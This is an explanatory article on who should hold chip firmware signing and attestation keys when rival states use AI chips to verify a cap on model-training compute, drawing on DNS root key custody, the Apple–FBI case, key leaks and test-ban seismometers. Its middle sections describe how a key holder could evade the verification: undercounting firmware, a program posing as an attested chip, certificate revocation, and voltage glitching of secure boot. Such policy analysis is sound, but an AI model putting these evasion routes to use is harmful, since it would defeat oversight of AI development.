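# Threshold and split-key custody of firmware signing and attestation keys among rival states

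## What firmware signing keys and attestation keys control

A firmware signing key is a private cryptographic key used to sign firmware so that a chip will accept it. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads first and that controls how the chip works. Attestation keys sign a chip's reports about which chip it is and what firmware it runs, or certify the keys that sign those reports. Today the company that designs a chip normally holds both the firmware signing key and the key at the top of the attestation system. Custody means who stores these keys, who may use them and on what conditions.

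Custody becomes a diplomatic problem when rival states want to use AI chips to check an agreement between them, such as a cap on the computation used to train one AI model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report the work they have done, give evidence of how many chips are connected together, prove their location, and stop working without a licence. Much of this is still at the research stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones treaty verification needs most are also the least mature. Nearly all of these mechanisms would run as firmware or report through attestation, so whoever holds the keys could undermine them.

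### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so it works as a fingerprint. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the owner computes its hash and feeds the hash and the private key into a signing algorithm, which produces the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it with the public key, as NIST, the US standards institute, sets out in its signature standard.

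A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key approved exactly this file. It does not show that the file is safe or that the signer understood it. The signature does not expire, so the system that checks it will keep accepting the file unless it has some other reason to reject it.

### From power-on to running firmware

In secure boot, permanent code in the chip checks that firmware has a valid signature before the firmware runs. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification for data-centre equipment by engineers from Microsoft, Google, Intel and other firms, describes the usual sequence.

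When the power comes on, the chip starts with code in read-only memory, which no update can alter. The chip also has fuses, one-way switches that the manufacturer burns to permanently store the hash of the firmware signer's public key. The boot code copies the firmware and its accompanying public key from ordinary storage into memory inside the chip, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and its use. It hashes the public key and, if the result matches the hash in the fuses, uses that key to verify the signature on the firmware. This first piece of firmware runs only if the signature is valid, and it can then check the next piece in the same way. If a check fails, the chip looks for another copy or starts a recovery procedure, which must also require a valid signature.

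Fuses take up space on a chip, so storing a hash instead of full public keys saves a lot of room. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, stores a 48-byte hash in fuses in place of public keys as long as 2,592 bytes.

A firmware signature stays valid after a flaw is found, so even if version 8 repairs a serious flaw in version 7, an attacker could load version 7 again and exploit it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the chip that can only go up. Caliptra compares the version number in the signed firmware with the counter and refuses anything lower, even if its signature is valid. The counter needs room for at least 64 steps, which the designers expect vendors to use sparingly. In one scheme that Open Compute Project describes, the chip advances its counter when a validly signed header contains the command to do so. The signer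 can therefore make older firmware permanently unusable, which is a problem for anyone who distrusts the signer.

A chip can require more than one signature on its firmware. Caliptra requires signatures from both the vendor and the chip's owner, typically a cloud company. The manufacturer can fix the hash of the owner's key in fuses too. The Open Compute Project's rule for such devices is that neither signature may override the other.

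### Attestation

Secure boot stops a chip from running unapproved firmware, but it gives an inspector in another country no evidence of what the chip is running. The inspector needs a report from the chip. During startup, each stage of firmware hashes the next and records the hash before handing over control. The chip can then sign a report of these hashes with its device key, a private key held only in that chip.

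The inspector now has a signature but doesn't know whose key made it. A certificate is a short signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular thing. The certifying key, today usually the vendor's, signs a certificate for each device key at the factory. Vendors put intermediate keys between the top key and the factory, each certified by the one above. This forms a certificate chain that ends in a root certificate, which the inspector must already trust.

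The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' standard account of attestation, names the participants. The attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the verifier's result. Under an agreement between states, the attester would be a chip in one country and the relying party would be another country's government.

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, illustrates the whole exchange. NVIDIA has published little about how the chip works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip. The device key has two layers. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a permanent identity key into the chip's fuses. At start-up, the chip combines the secret in its fuses with hashes of its firmware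 to derive a working key, which the identity key then certifies. Changing the firmware changes the working key, so a chip with altered firmware cannot keep signing with the old one.

The verifier fetches a chain of five certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy of NVIDIA's, in case someone has tampered with the one the driver supplied. It checks every signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Then it requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The request includes a nonce, a fresh random number that must reappear in the signed reply. Without the nonce, someone could record one genuine reply and replay it for years. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the nonce match among the results its verifier returns. Finally, the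 verifier compares the hashes with reference values that it also downloads from NVIDIA.

So a foreign government that accepts the mathematics still depends on one company for the root certificate, revocation status and the list of good firmware. It cannot easily substitute its own authority, because NVIDIA does not support other parties' attestation certificates for the separate security chips on its boards. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, a 2026 note, seems right to argue that attestation moves the question of trust to the vendor's endorsements and key management rather than resolving it.

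### Where the keys live, and the k-of-n rule

Vendors keep important private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store a private key and sign with it without releasing it. According to the definitions in NIST's *hardware security module (HSM)* entry, these devices should also resist intrusion and show evidence of tampering.

In practice, "the key" is several keys arranged in levels. Open Compute Project recommends that the private key matching the fuses sign only lists of other keys, and that those other keys sign the firmware. The top key's HSM can then stay offline while engineers use a working HSM to sign each release. Certifying keys are layered in a similar way. For its network switches, NVIDIA describes a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and below that an authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies devices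 directly. Whoever controls a top key can authorize new keys beneath it, so arguments about custody tend to focus on the top keys. Custody of factory-level certifying keys also matters, because anyone who controls one of them can certify a device that does not exist.

An HSM signs whatever its authorised operators submit. To stop one operator or government from acting alone, designers use a quorum, or k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of n named parties to take part before anyone can use the key or before a chip accepts the signature. With k = 3 and n = 5, any three parties can approve an update, but two cannot. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 parties, which is also three here. The HSM's access controls, the mathematics of the key (secret sharing or threshold signatures), or the chip can enforce this rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,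 2025) gives short code for the chip version. The chip hashes the update, checks the attached signatures, skips unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures from different parties.

### Two rival states and one vendor

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, both run large data centres on chips from a vendor in A. They agree to cap the computation used to train any model, and they rely on firmware to count the operations and on attestation to report the counts to each other. The vendor keeps its HSMs in A, where the government can order it to use them.

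If A alone controls firmware signing, it can have the vendor sign a version that disables B's chips on a chosen date, or one that copies B's data to somewhere A can collect it. B's chips will accept either version as genuine. If the new version also advances the rollback counter, B cannot return to the old one. Someone still has to load the firmware, though, and on the H100 much of it arrives with driver releases that the operator installs. B could decline all updates and live with the known flaws, unless the agreement itself requires current firmware or a periodic licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) raises a similar concern, that a bloc that designed the other side's licensing mechanism could plant flaws in it and later use them to restrict the other side's chips.

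A can also use the firmware signing key to sign firmware for its own chips. Firmware that undercounts operations would free A's chips from the limit while B's chips stayed under it. Attestation gives B some protection, because altered firmware has a new hash that B's verifier would not find on its list. But if B takes its reference values from the vendor, A can have the new hash added. And if the undercounting code is hidden in a release that B has already accepted, the hash will match and B will not detect the problem. This is a realistic worry with current chips, since Gu and colleagues found that most elements of the H100's protection system remain closed to outsiders.

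Caliptra's owner signature would solve half of the problem. If B's operators hold the owner key for B's chips, A cannot change the firmware on those chips by itself. But on A's own chips, the vendor and the owner are both in A, so B has no control over what firmware those chips run.

The certifying key lets A pass off a program as a chip. A writes a program that imitates a chip, generates a device key for it, and has the vendor certify that key as though it belonged to a manufactured chip. When B's verifier sends a nonce, the program signs a reply containing the approved firmware hashes and any operation count A chooses, and every certificate in the chain is valid. If the agreed firmware only counts and reports operations, A needs nothing more, because its real chips can do the forbidden work while the program sends the replies. If the firmware also enforces the limit, A must get around that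 too, for instance with the firmware signing key. Inspectors inside A's data centres would make the substitution harder, but the certificates would not help them detect it.

A can also use a simulated chip to steal a confidential model if B believes the chip is genuine and sends the model to it, perhaps for joint testing. And A could have the vendor revoke the certificates of B's chips, so that honest reports from B fail the check.

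If the vendor were in B, the roles would be reversed but the problem would remain. In *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's AI chips, the vendor embeds a key in each chip's fuses, and the chip checks at start-up that the manufacturer signed its firmware.

### Misuse, theft and flaws

Everything A does with the vendor's keys in this example is misuse, meaning that the rightful holder signs something it should not. Misuse differs from theft, in which an outsider obtains the private key. HSMs guard against theft by never releasing the key, and a vendor that discovers a theft can retire the stolen key. Caliptra, for instance, lets a vendor revoke a compromised firmware key and move to the next one whose hash is already in the fuses. These measures do little against misuse, because an HSM in the vendor's building still produces a valid signature when A's government orders one, and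 the vendor is unlikely to revoke its own key for having complied.

CHIPS Alliance warns that someone in the supply chain, positioned between a new chip and the HSM that certifies it, could submit their own certificate request. The vendor would then certify a false device even though no one had stolen the key or meant to abuse it.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the chip may need no key at all. In the most common physical attack on secure boot, according to Petrie and Aarne, the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and on a chip without defences the check wrongly passes. Designers can catch this by repeating important steps and comparing the results. Weaknesses that enter during design or fabrication are harder to deal with. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya,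 Kryś and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can patch such weaknesses once the chips are in use. They also cite a survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. Dividing the signing key among ten states does not remove a bypass, meaning any feature or flaw that gives control without a valid signature.

Views on custody depend largely on which of these dangers people fear most. Some would leave each key with one organisation, monitored through witnesses, records and audits, because a single holder is simpler to run and can act quickly when firmware needs repair. Supporters of joint signing answer that watching a rival misuse a key does not stop it. They want chips to accept firmware only when several states, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers, have signed it. Others are more concerned with the chip's design,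 because if the vendor in A designed it, B must worry about bypasses whoever signs the firmware. They think the states should first agree on a design that both can examine, or find a way to verify that needs no shared chip. Cankaya and colleagues take the second approach, with a device that records a data centre's network traffic and contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

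## The case for one watched key holder, and the DNS root key

The root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) is the best-known private key that one organisation keeps in front of witnesses. DNS turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a public file that lists the servers for every ending, such as .com, .cn and .ru. The root key signs a short list of other keys. The US company Verisign holds one of these keys and uses it to sign the root zone, so a computer that trusts the root key can tell whether anyone has altered the file.

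Whoever controls the root key has final technical control over what the root zone contains. Someone who misused it could make computers accept a false root zone and send a country's traffic to the wrong place. From 2007 to 2010, governments, companies and engineers argued over who should hold the key. They considered dividing it among several organisations but chose a single holder, for reasons a chip vendor could also give today.

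### The dispute of 2007 to 2010

In March 2007 the German news service Heise reported that the US Department of Homeland Security wanted the DNS root key under firm US control. The story, which circulated as *U.S. Department of Homeland Security wants master key for root DNS* (2007), came out of a Lisbon meeting of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the DNS. The story may have had little basis. Washington Technology's *DHS wants 'keys to the Internet'* (2007) traced the idea to a federal contractor and found no official action by the department, and a US official told UPI that the row was "silly". But European Commission officials were already discussing the matter, and who held the key had become a diplomatic question.

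The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, wanted to take the key away from governments altogether. *Securing The Root* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2007) proposed distributing the authority to sign without creating an intergovernmental body to share it. The group's *A proposal for signing the root* would give several non-governmental operators their own root keys. Verisign would assemble the operators' public keys into one list. Each operator would sign the list and its own copy of the root zone, and Verisign would merge the copies. A computer could then check the root zone against any one of the operators' keys.

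This design handles an operator going offline well, but it offers little protection against a dishonest one, which could sign an altered root zone that any computer relying on it would accept. To address this, the group proposed that Verisign and the other operators audit the merged file before publication. In k-of-n terms, though, the scheme is 1 of n, so each additional operator is another party able to sign something false. A reader commenting on the proposal raised a separate objection, that the operators would have little choice but to sign blindly whatever Verisign gave them.

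In October 2008, NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that then approved every change to the root zone, asked for public comment in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008). The document set out six options, and only the last divided the root key. NTIA called this "M of N", which means the same as k of n. In the diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, each party holds a fragment of the key itself. NTIA warned that more participants would make the key harder to manage, so it applied the idea only to the root key and not to Verisign's zone key, which is used every day.

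Verisign had submitted its own plan two weeks earlier. Its *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) would have given control of the root key to the twelve organisations that run the root servers, the machines that publish the root zone. The company suggested a threshold of one fewer than half of those taking part, which is five if all twelve do. It argued that a single holder could fail or be captured by others who want control of the root zone.

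Under this plan, however, the twelve organisations would never have held any of the key. Each would receive a token and choose a PIN. The token would only identify its owner to the HSM, which would stay in VeriSign's secure building in Mountain View, California. Once a year the organisations would meet there to authorise twelve signed lists of keys, one for each month, which VeriSign would store and use as they fell due. NTIA classed the plan under its fifth option, in which VeriSign is the key operator, while the Internet Governance Project classed it under the sixth. Both classifications were reasonable, since the plan divided permission to use the key among the organisations but left the key with VeriSign.

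The threshold of five drew the sharpest criticism. Only three of the twelve organisations were outside the United States, and the Internet Governance Project (2008) told NTIA that the nine American ones could therefore sign without foreign consent. The three foreign ones could not have blocked a signature either, because blocking one took eight organisations. In a post written days after the plan appeared, the group counted by server (VeriSign ran two of the thirteen) and found ten under US law and six over which the US government had substantial influence. It wanted a threshold above six and preferably above ten, but conceded that a high threshold makes it harder to assemble enough signers. On VeriSign's count, a threshold of ten would have guaranteed one foreign signature, but any three organisations could then have stopped all signing. The group also suggested choosing more independent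 parties, which seems better to me than raising the threshold, because a quorum of allies gives an outsider no protection at any threshold.

Engineers disagreed about whether dividing the key was worthwhile. In *Response to NTIA NoI on DNSSEC-signing the DNS root*, Reid (2008) found four of the six options technically acceptable and preferred the sixth on political grounds, because it could prevent any one organisation or jurisdiction from controlling the key. Reid also wanted a backup site in another country, in case export controls or other laws stopped the key from being moved abroad. In *NTIA NoI*, a post to a European network operators' mailing list, a contributor signing as bill objected that nobody had used M of N at any significant scale and that the code and working practice might not be ready. In CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root*, a group of DNS security specialists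 mostly wanted signing to start soon and were content to leave it to an organisation already trusted with the root zone.

NTIA settled the matter in 2009. In May, Dengate Thrush (2009), writing for ICANN, noted that the Commerce Department had already decided to give VeriSign the zone key, and argued that the wider community would be most likely to support ICANN as manager of the root key. ICANN (2009) announced this division of labour in June and stressed that it was interim. According to slides by Heineman (2009) of NTIA, the department would set baseline technical requirements and approve the details. NTIA's *Availability of Testing and Evaluation Report and Intent To Proceed* (2010) approved the last stage, and the signed root zone went into full use in July 2010.

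ICANN did adopt a quorum, but as a check on its own access to the HSMs. It invited outside volunteers to its ceremonies and gave them roles much like those VeriSign had planned for the twelve organisations. The interim arrangement is now in its seventeenth year. The Internet Governance Project warned in 2008 that once the world's computers relied on one root key, changing who held it would become very expensive, and so far that has proved right. States choosing a first holder for a firmware key should probably expect to keep that holder.

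### The rules in 2026

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate, operates the root key as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the function that manages the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the current rules. PTI keeps the key in HSMs at two sites. To activate an HSM, three of that site's seven Crypto Officers must insert their credentials one after another, and enough officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

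A second group of seven volunteers guards against the loss of the equipment. PTI keeps backup copies of the root key, encrypted with a separate backup key. Secret sharing divides the backup key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. No person or organisation may hold the whole backup key, and each volunteer must prove once a year that they still have their share.

PTI may use the root key only to sign the root zone's list of keys and to prove that it possesses the root key. Before signing, PTI must authenticate the keys that Verisign submits. A signature may last no more than 21 days and may not expire more than 180 days in the future. The two organisations work a quarter at a time. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign sends a file with nine sets of keys, each covering about ten days, and PTI signs them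 all at one ceremony.

Only PTI staff in trusted roles may carry copies of a new key between the sites, and the copies travel on smartcards or backup HSMs in sealed, tamper-evident bags. If anyone loses track of even one bag on the way, PTI must treat the key as compromised and never use it. PTI cannot use the key until every copy has arrived. After a key is replaced, PTI keeps it for 30 days and then destroys it at the next ceremony at each site, and may not archive it.

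### What the volunteers hold

None of the volunteers holds the signing key or any part of it. IANA requires everything needed to activate the HSMs to stay inside the facility, so the Crypto Officers' smartcards remain there in safe deposit boxes, and the officers take home the keys to their boxes. The PIN adds almost no security, because the published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card. The recovery volunteers take their shares home, but even five shares would be useless without a backup copy of the root key, and those copies stay at the sites.

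IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* gives each volunteer's country:

| Group | What each person holds | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Crypto Officers, east site | Key to a box containing an access card | Australia, Chile, Czechia, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe |
| Seven Crypto Officers, west site | Key to a box containing an access card | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania |
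| Seven recovery share holders | One share of the backup key | China, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two) |

Twelve more people are in reserve, five from the United States, three from the Netherlands and one each from Canada, Morocco, Palestine and Taiwan. A Russian, Dmitry Burkov, was a Crypto Officer from 2010 to 2023. The volunteers come from the DNS technical community and do not represent their governments.

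### Sixteen years of operation

IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. Unplanned events tested the key's management harder than the audits did.

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA added an exception to its policy that lets PTI sign more than 180 days ahead if it has reason to fear that it cannot hold later ceremonies on time. Verisign and senior executives on both sides must consent. PTI stores the extra signatures and releases them to Verisign as they come within the normal limit.

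The root key's holder can sign in advance because it knows what it will have to sign, and Verisign can generate those keys months early. A chip vendor cannot sign a repair for a flaw nobody has found yet, so under the same rules a pandemic or a closed border would disrupt firmware signing much more.

The next difficulty came in April 2023, when IANA learned that the maker of its HSMs would stop producing them and had no successor model. IANA had picked that model partly because it was the only viable one that met the required US standard, according to a notice copied in *DNS security and key ceremonies*. That same month, IANA generated a new root key on the old devices. It then bought spares and looked for another supplier, according to its *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans*. IANA eventually abandoned the 2023 key, and ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024)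 named a device from Thales as the preferred replacement.

PTI generated the current key on the new HSMs in April 2024 and took it to the second site that July. Verisign, which had used the same discontinued model, moved its zone key to Thales devices in July 2025 (Wessels, 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*). A root key on new hardware began signing the root zone's keys three and a half years after the manufacturer's decision.

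That key took over on 11 October 2026, only the second change of root key since 2010. ICANN had postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says ICANN reported four days after the 2026 change that the switch had gone as planned but some systems had been affected, and that it was still assessing reports of the problems. PTI is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

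The trade newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major outages, only isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail had stopped on servers running older versions of Ubuntu. An owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware recognised only the old key. Most computers that check DNS signatures can learn a new root key automatically if they receive it alongside the old one for long enough. A chip with a single key hash burned into its fuses, like the router, recognises only one key, but no update can change that. Caliptra's spare hashes are one way around this, but the vendor has to choose them at manufacture.

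### The argument for a single holder

The history of the DNS root key supports having a single holder. ICANN and its affiliate PTI have kept each successive root key safe since 2010 while replacing the equipment and most of the volunteers, which they could do because somebody had the authority to decide. When the HSM maker withdrew, IANA chose another model, revised its own policy to allow it and discarded a key it had just made. Rival states sharing that authority might have argued for years about the replacement HSM. For a suspected theft, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assigns one team to assess the evidence and one committee to approve critical decisions.

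PTI also broadcasts its ceremonies live, as the page for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) shows, and publishes the audit footage. An employee who wanted to misuse the key would have to deceive both the officers in the room and everyone watching, or bypass the procedure entirely.

A chip vendor can also argue that firmware sometimes needs urgent repair. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that lets an attacker take over a chip remotely. The vendor's engineers know the code and have the equipment to test a fix, and a vendor that holds the key can sign the fix as soon as it works. If several states must approve the fix first, every chip stays exposed while their experts examine it. Each approver can also compare the new firmware with the old to find the flaw, then attack its rivals' chips before they receive the repair.

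Responsibility is also clearer with one key holder. If an update disables thousands of chips, customers know who wrote it, who signed it and who has to fix it. The Internet Governance Project saw an advantage in spreading liability for mistakes among several key operators. A vendor could reasonably call that a defect, since each signer could blame the others.

VeriSign made a version of this case in 2008, even while proposing to share control. Kane (2008) presented the company as a custodian with documented processes, clear roles and experienced staff. In its written plan, VeriSign warned that passing the root zone between organisations would create more opportunities for tampering, corruption and delay. A vendor could accept the same compromise by keeping the HSM in its own building and letting outsiders control access to it.

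Still, the DNS root key does not show that a closely watched holder can sign quickly. PTI must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is far too slow for a serious firmware flaw. The DNS can tolerate this delay because Verisign signs each new version of the root zone with its own key, without the volunteers. A vendor with a top key and a working key could likewise hold witnessed ceremonies only for the top key. But the working key signs the firmware, so firmware would be signed without witnesses.

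This matters less in the DNS because the root zone is a public file, and anyone can notice a wrong entry in it. Still, *Control is Dead Long Live Control* (2022), from the Russian policy institute PIR Center, complains that Verisign answers only to the US government for this work and discloses little about the server from which it distributes the root zone. The same complaint would carry more weight for firmware, which is much harder to check than the root zone and which vendors mostly keep secret.

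### Whether a rival could rely on it

Both sites are in the United States, the east site in Culpeper, Virginia, and the west site in El Segundo, California, where PTI installed the present key at IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024). Reid's backup site in another jurisdiction was never set up. A second site on the opposite coast protects against an earthquake but not against a federal court order.

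US law also binds the operator. ICANN and PTI are California non-profit corporations, and PTI uses ICANN's facilities, property and staff, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). Verisign is a US company. The US government announced in 2014 that it would give up its formal role in approving changes to the root zone, according to Verisign and ICANN's *Verisign/ICANN Proposal in Response to NTIA Request* (2015), and it did so in 2016. But the organisations and their HSMs remain within reach of American courts.

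The HSMs must meet FIPS 140, a US federal standard, and the backups must be encrypted with algorithms from a list set by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. A rival might suspect both the standard and the list. The standard also narrowed the choice of equipment. CircleID's 2010 essay *DNSSEC Root Signature, Almost There!* observed that the government's requirements left a single supplier for the HSM. That supplier's exit thirteen years later forced the whole replacement.

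The volunteers do not change this much. If the US government ordered PTI to sign something false, the HSMs and the officers' cards would already be within its jurisdiction, with the cards locked in safe deposit boxes. Forcing the boxes open would violate the policy and might leave traces, but it would not require the officers' consent. No current Crypto Officer comes from China or Russia. China's one volunteer holds a recovery share, and it takes three share holders to block a recovery.

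The 2010 essay called the volunteers a nice attempt at formal transparency, "but far from essential". It argued that only people who distrusted the US government and expected an attack aimed specifically at their own traffic had reason to fear false root signatures. Most internet users are not in that position, but two states checking each other's AI chips are, because each distrusts the other's government and has reason to think itself a target.

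Such states would also find it harder to leave the arrangement than countries that rely on the DNS root key, because a chip's owner cannot replace the key hash in its fuses. A country that lost confidence in ICANN could sign its own copy of the root zone and tell its networks to trust a different key. This would have serious drawbacks, as the Internet Governance Project pointed out, but the possibility gives ICANN a reason to act responsibly.

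Rivals could keep the single holder but move it, for example by placing the HSMs with an international organisation in a neutral country. They would need HSMs that neither side had designed, legal immunity for the site and its staff, and a host able to resist pressure from both. This would be a real improvement on a vendor's own building, particularly for a top key used a few times a year. But one organisation could still sign alone. If it did, the witnesses might prove it afterwards, but the chips would already have accepted the firmware.

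## The case for requiring several states to sign

Under joint signing, a government that wanted to misuse its signing key would first have to persuade a rival to sign too. Whether this is worth the extra delay and bargaining depends on how badly a sole signer is likely to fail, and there is some historical evidence about this.

### What has happened to sole signers

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The judge told Apple to supply software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. The FBI needed Apple to sign the software as well as write it, because an iPhone checks for Apple's signature before loading its software. The order required the software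 to work on that phone only and allowed Apple to keep it on its premises.

Apple refused, arguing that the All Writs Act of 1789, the general statute the government relied on, did not let a court make a company write and sign code to weaken its own product, and that more such orders would follow. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it another possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped its request, so no appeals court decided in this case whether the US government may compel a company to sign code.

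Both sides of the custody debate can use this case. Apple fought the order in public and never signed, which shows that a large vendor will not always obey its government. But Apple was resisting a police request about one phone. A vendor under a secret national security order, during a confrontation with the country that owns the chips, would be in a weaker position, and its customers might never learn of the order. If the iPhone had also required a signature from an organisation in another country, a Californian court would have struggled to obtain it, but the FBI would still have got in because it used a bypass.

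Sole signers have also had their keys stolen. In spring 2023 the ransomware group Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and later published stolen files. The firmware security company Binarly found that these included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is a form of secure boot that stores a hash of the computer maker's key in fuses, so MSI could not replace those keys on machines it had already sold.

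PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024, resulted more from carelessness than theft. American Megatrends, whose firmware many PC makers build on, supplied it with a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST", which each maker was supposed to replace with its own. Acer, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others shipped hundreds of models with the test key still in place as the top key of secure boot. Someone had put the private half on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so anyone who found it and had administrator access to an affected computer could bypass secure boot.

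Requiring several signatures makes the loss of one key much less dangerous. Suppose a chip requires signatures from three of five approvers, and each approver has a 5% chance of having its key stolen during the chip's life. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief can collect three keys is about 0.12%. PKfail is a reason to doubt independence, since one supplier's key exposed several competing companies. To get the full benefit, approvers would have to generate their keys on equipment from different makers.

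### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

A sole signer can also lose a rival's trust without any known misuse. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to meet US export limits for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' statements that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. A few days later its chief security officer said the chips had no kill switches either and never should, because hackers would find and exploit them.

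The regulator gave no public technical evidence when it made the accusation, and Nvidia could not prove its denial. Joint signing would prevent a vendor from adding a backdoor on its own in a later firmware release, but not from building one into the chip.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would track the chips' location through inspections, company attestations or signals sent by the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet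 the requirements.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept a security mechanism based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require one on exported chips. If it chose firmware, US law would require the vendor to sign that firmware, and the chips would run in countries that had no part in the decision. China has accused Nvidia of doing something similar in secret, though here the requirement would be lawful and public.

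The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In July, China objected to a move to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that it would further restrict China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it that week.

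### Simmons and the test-ban seismometers

Rival states faced a similar difficulty with seismometers in the 1970s. The United States wanted instruments on Soviet territory to check a proposed ban on nuclear tests. It feared that the Soviet Union would forge readings to hide a secret explosion, while the Soviet Union feared that the sealed equipment would send the United States information that the treaty did not cover.

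Gustavus Simmons worked on the problem for nearly two decades as a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, his 1988 paper, describes the designs in order, each fixing a fault in the one before.

Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found the first solution in 1972. The Soviet side had to be able to see the readings, so the station sent them unencrypted and added a short authenticator, a code computed from the whole message with a secret key and then encrypted. Nobody had yet published a public-key system, so the same key made and checked an authenticator, and the monitor had to keep it from the host until the message had arrived. The monitor then released the key, and the host recomputed the code to confirm that nothing was hidden in it. By using a new key for each short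 block of data, the designers could cut the host's wait to roughly a satellite round trip, but the host still had to trust the monitor during that time.

The second design removed the wait by using public-key cryptography. The package in the borehole holds the monitor's private key and erases it if anyone tampers with the package. The host has the matching public key, so it can read each message immediately, or even hold the message back until it has checked the contents. It can see that the readings contain nothing extra, although Simmons also found that the signature itself could carry a hidden message.

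This design let the monitor forge recordings, because it knew the private key. If the instruments recorded an explosion, the Soviet Union could say the Americans had made up the recording, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Simmons pointed out that this would matter a great deal to a monitor that wanted to convince the United Nations, but not to one that only meant to act on its own, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium. AI chips raise the same problem. If a vendor in state A holds the certifying key for state B's chips and a report says that B has exceeded the agreed computing cap, B can call the report a forgery, and no third country can tell whether it is.

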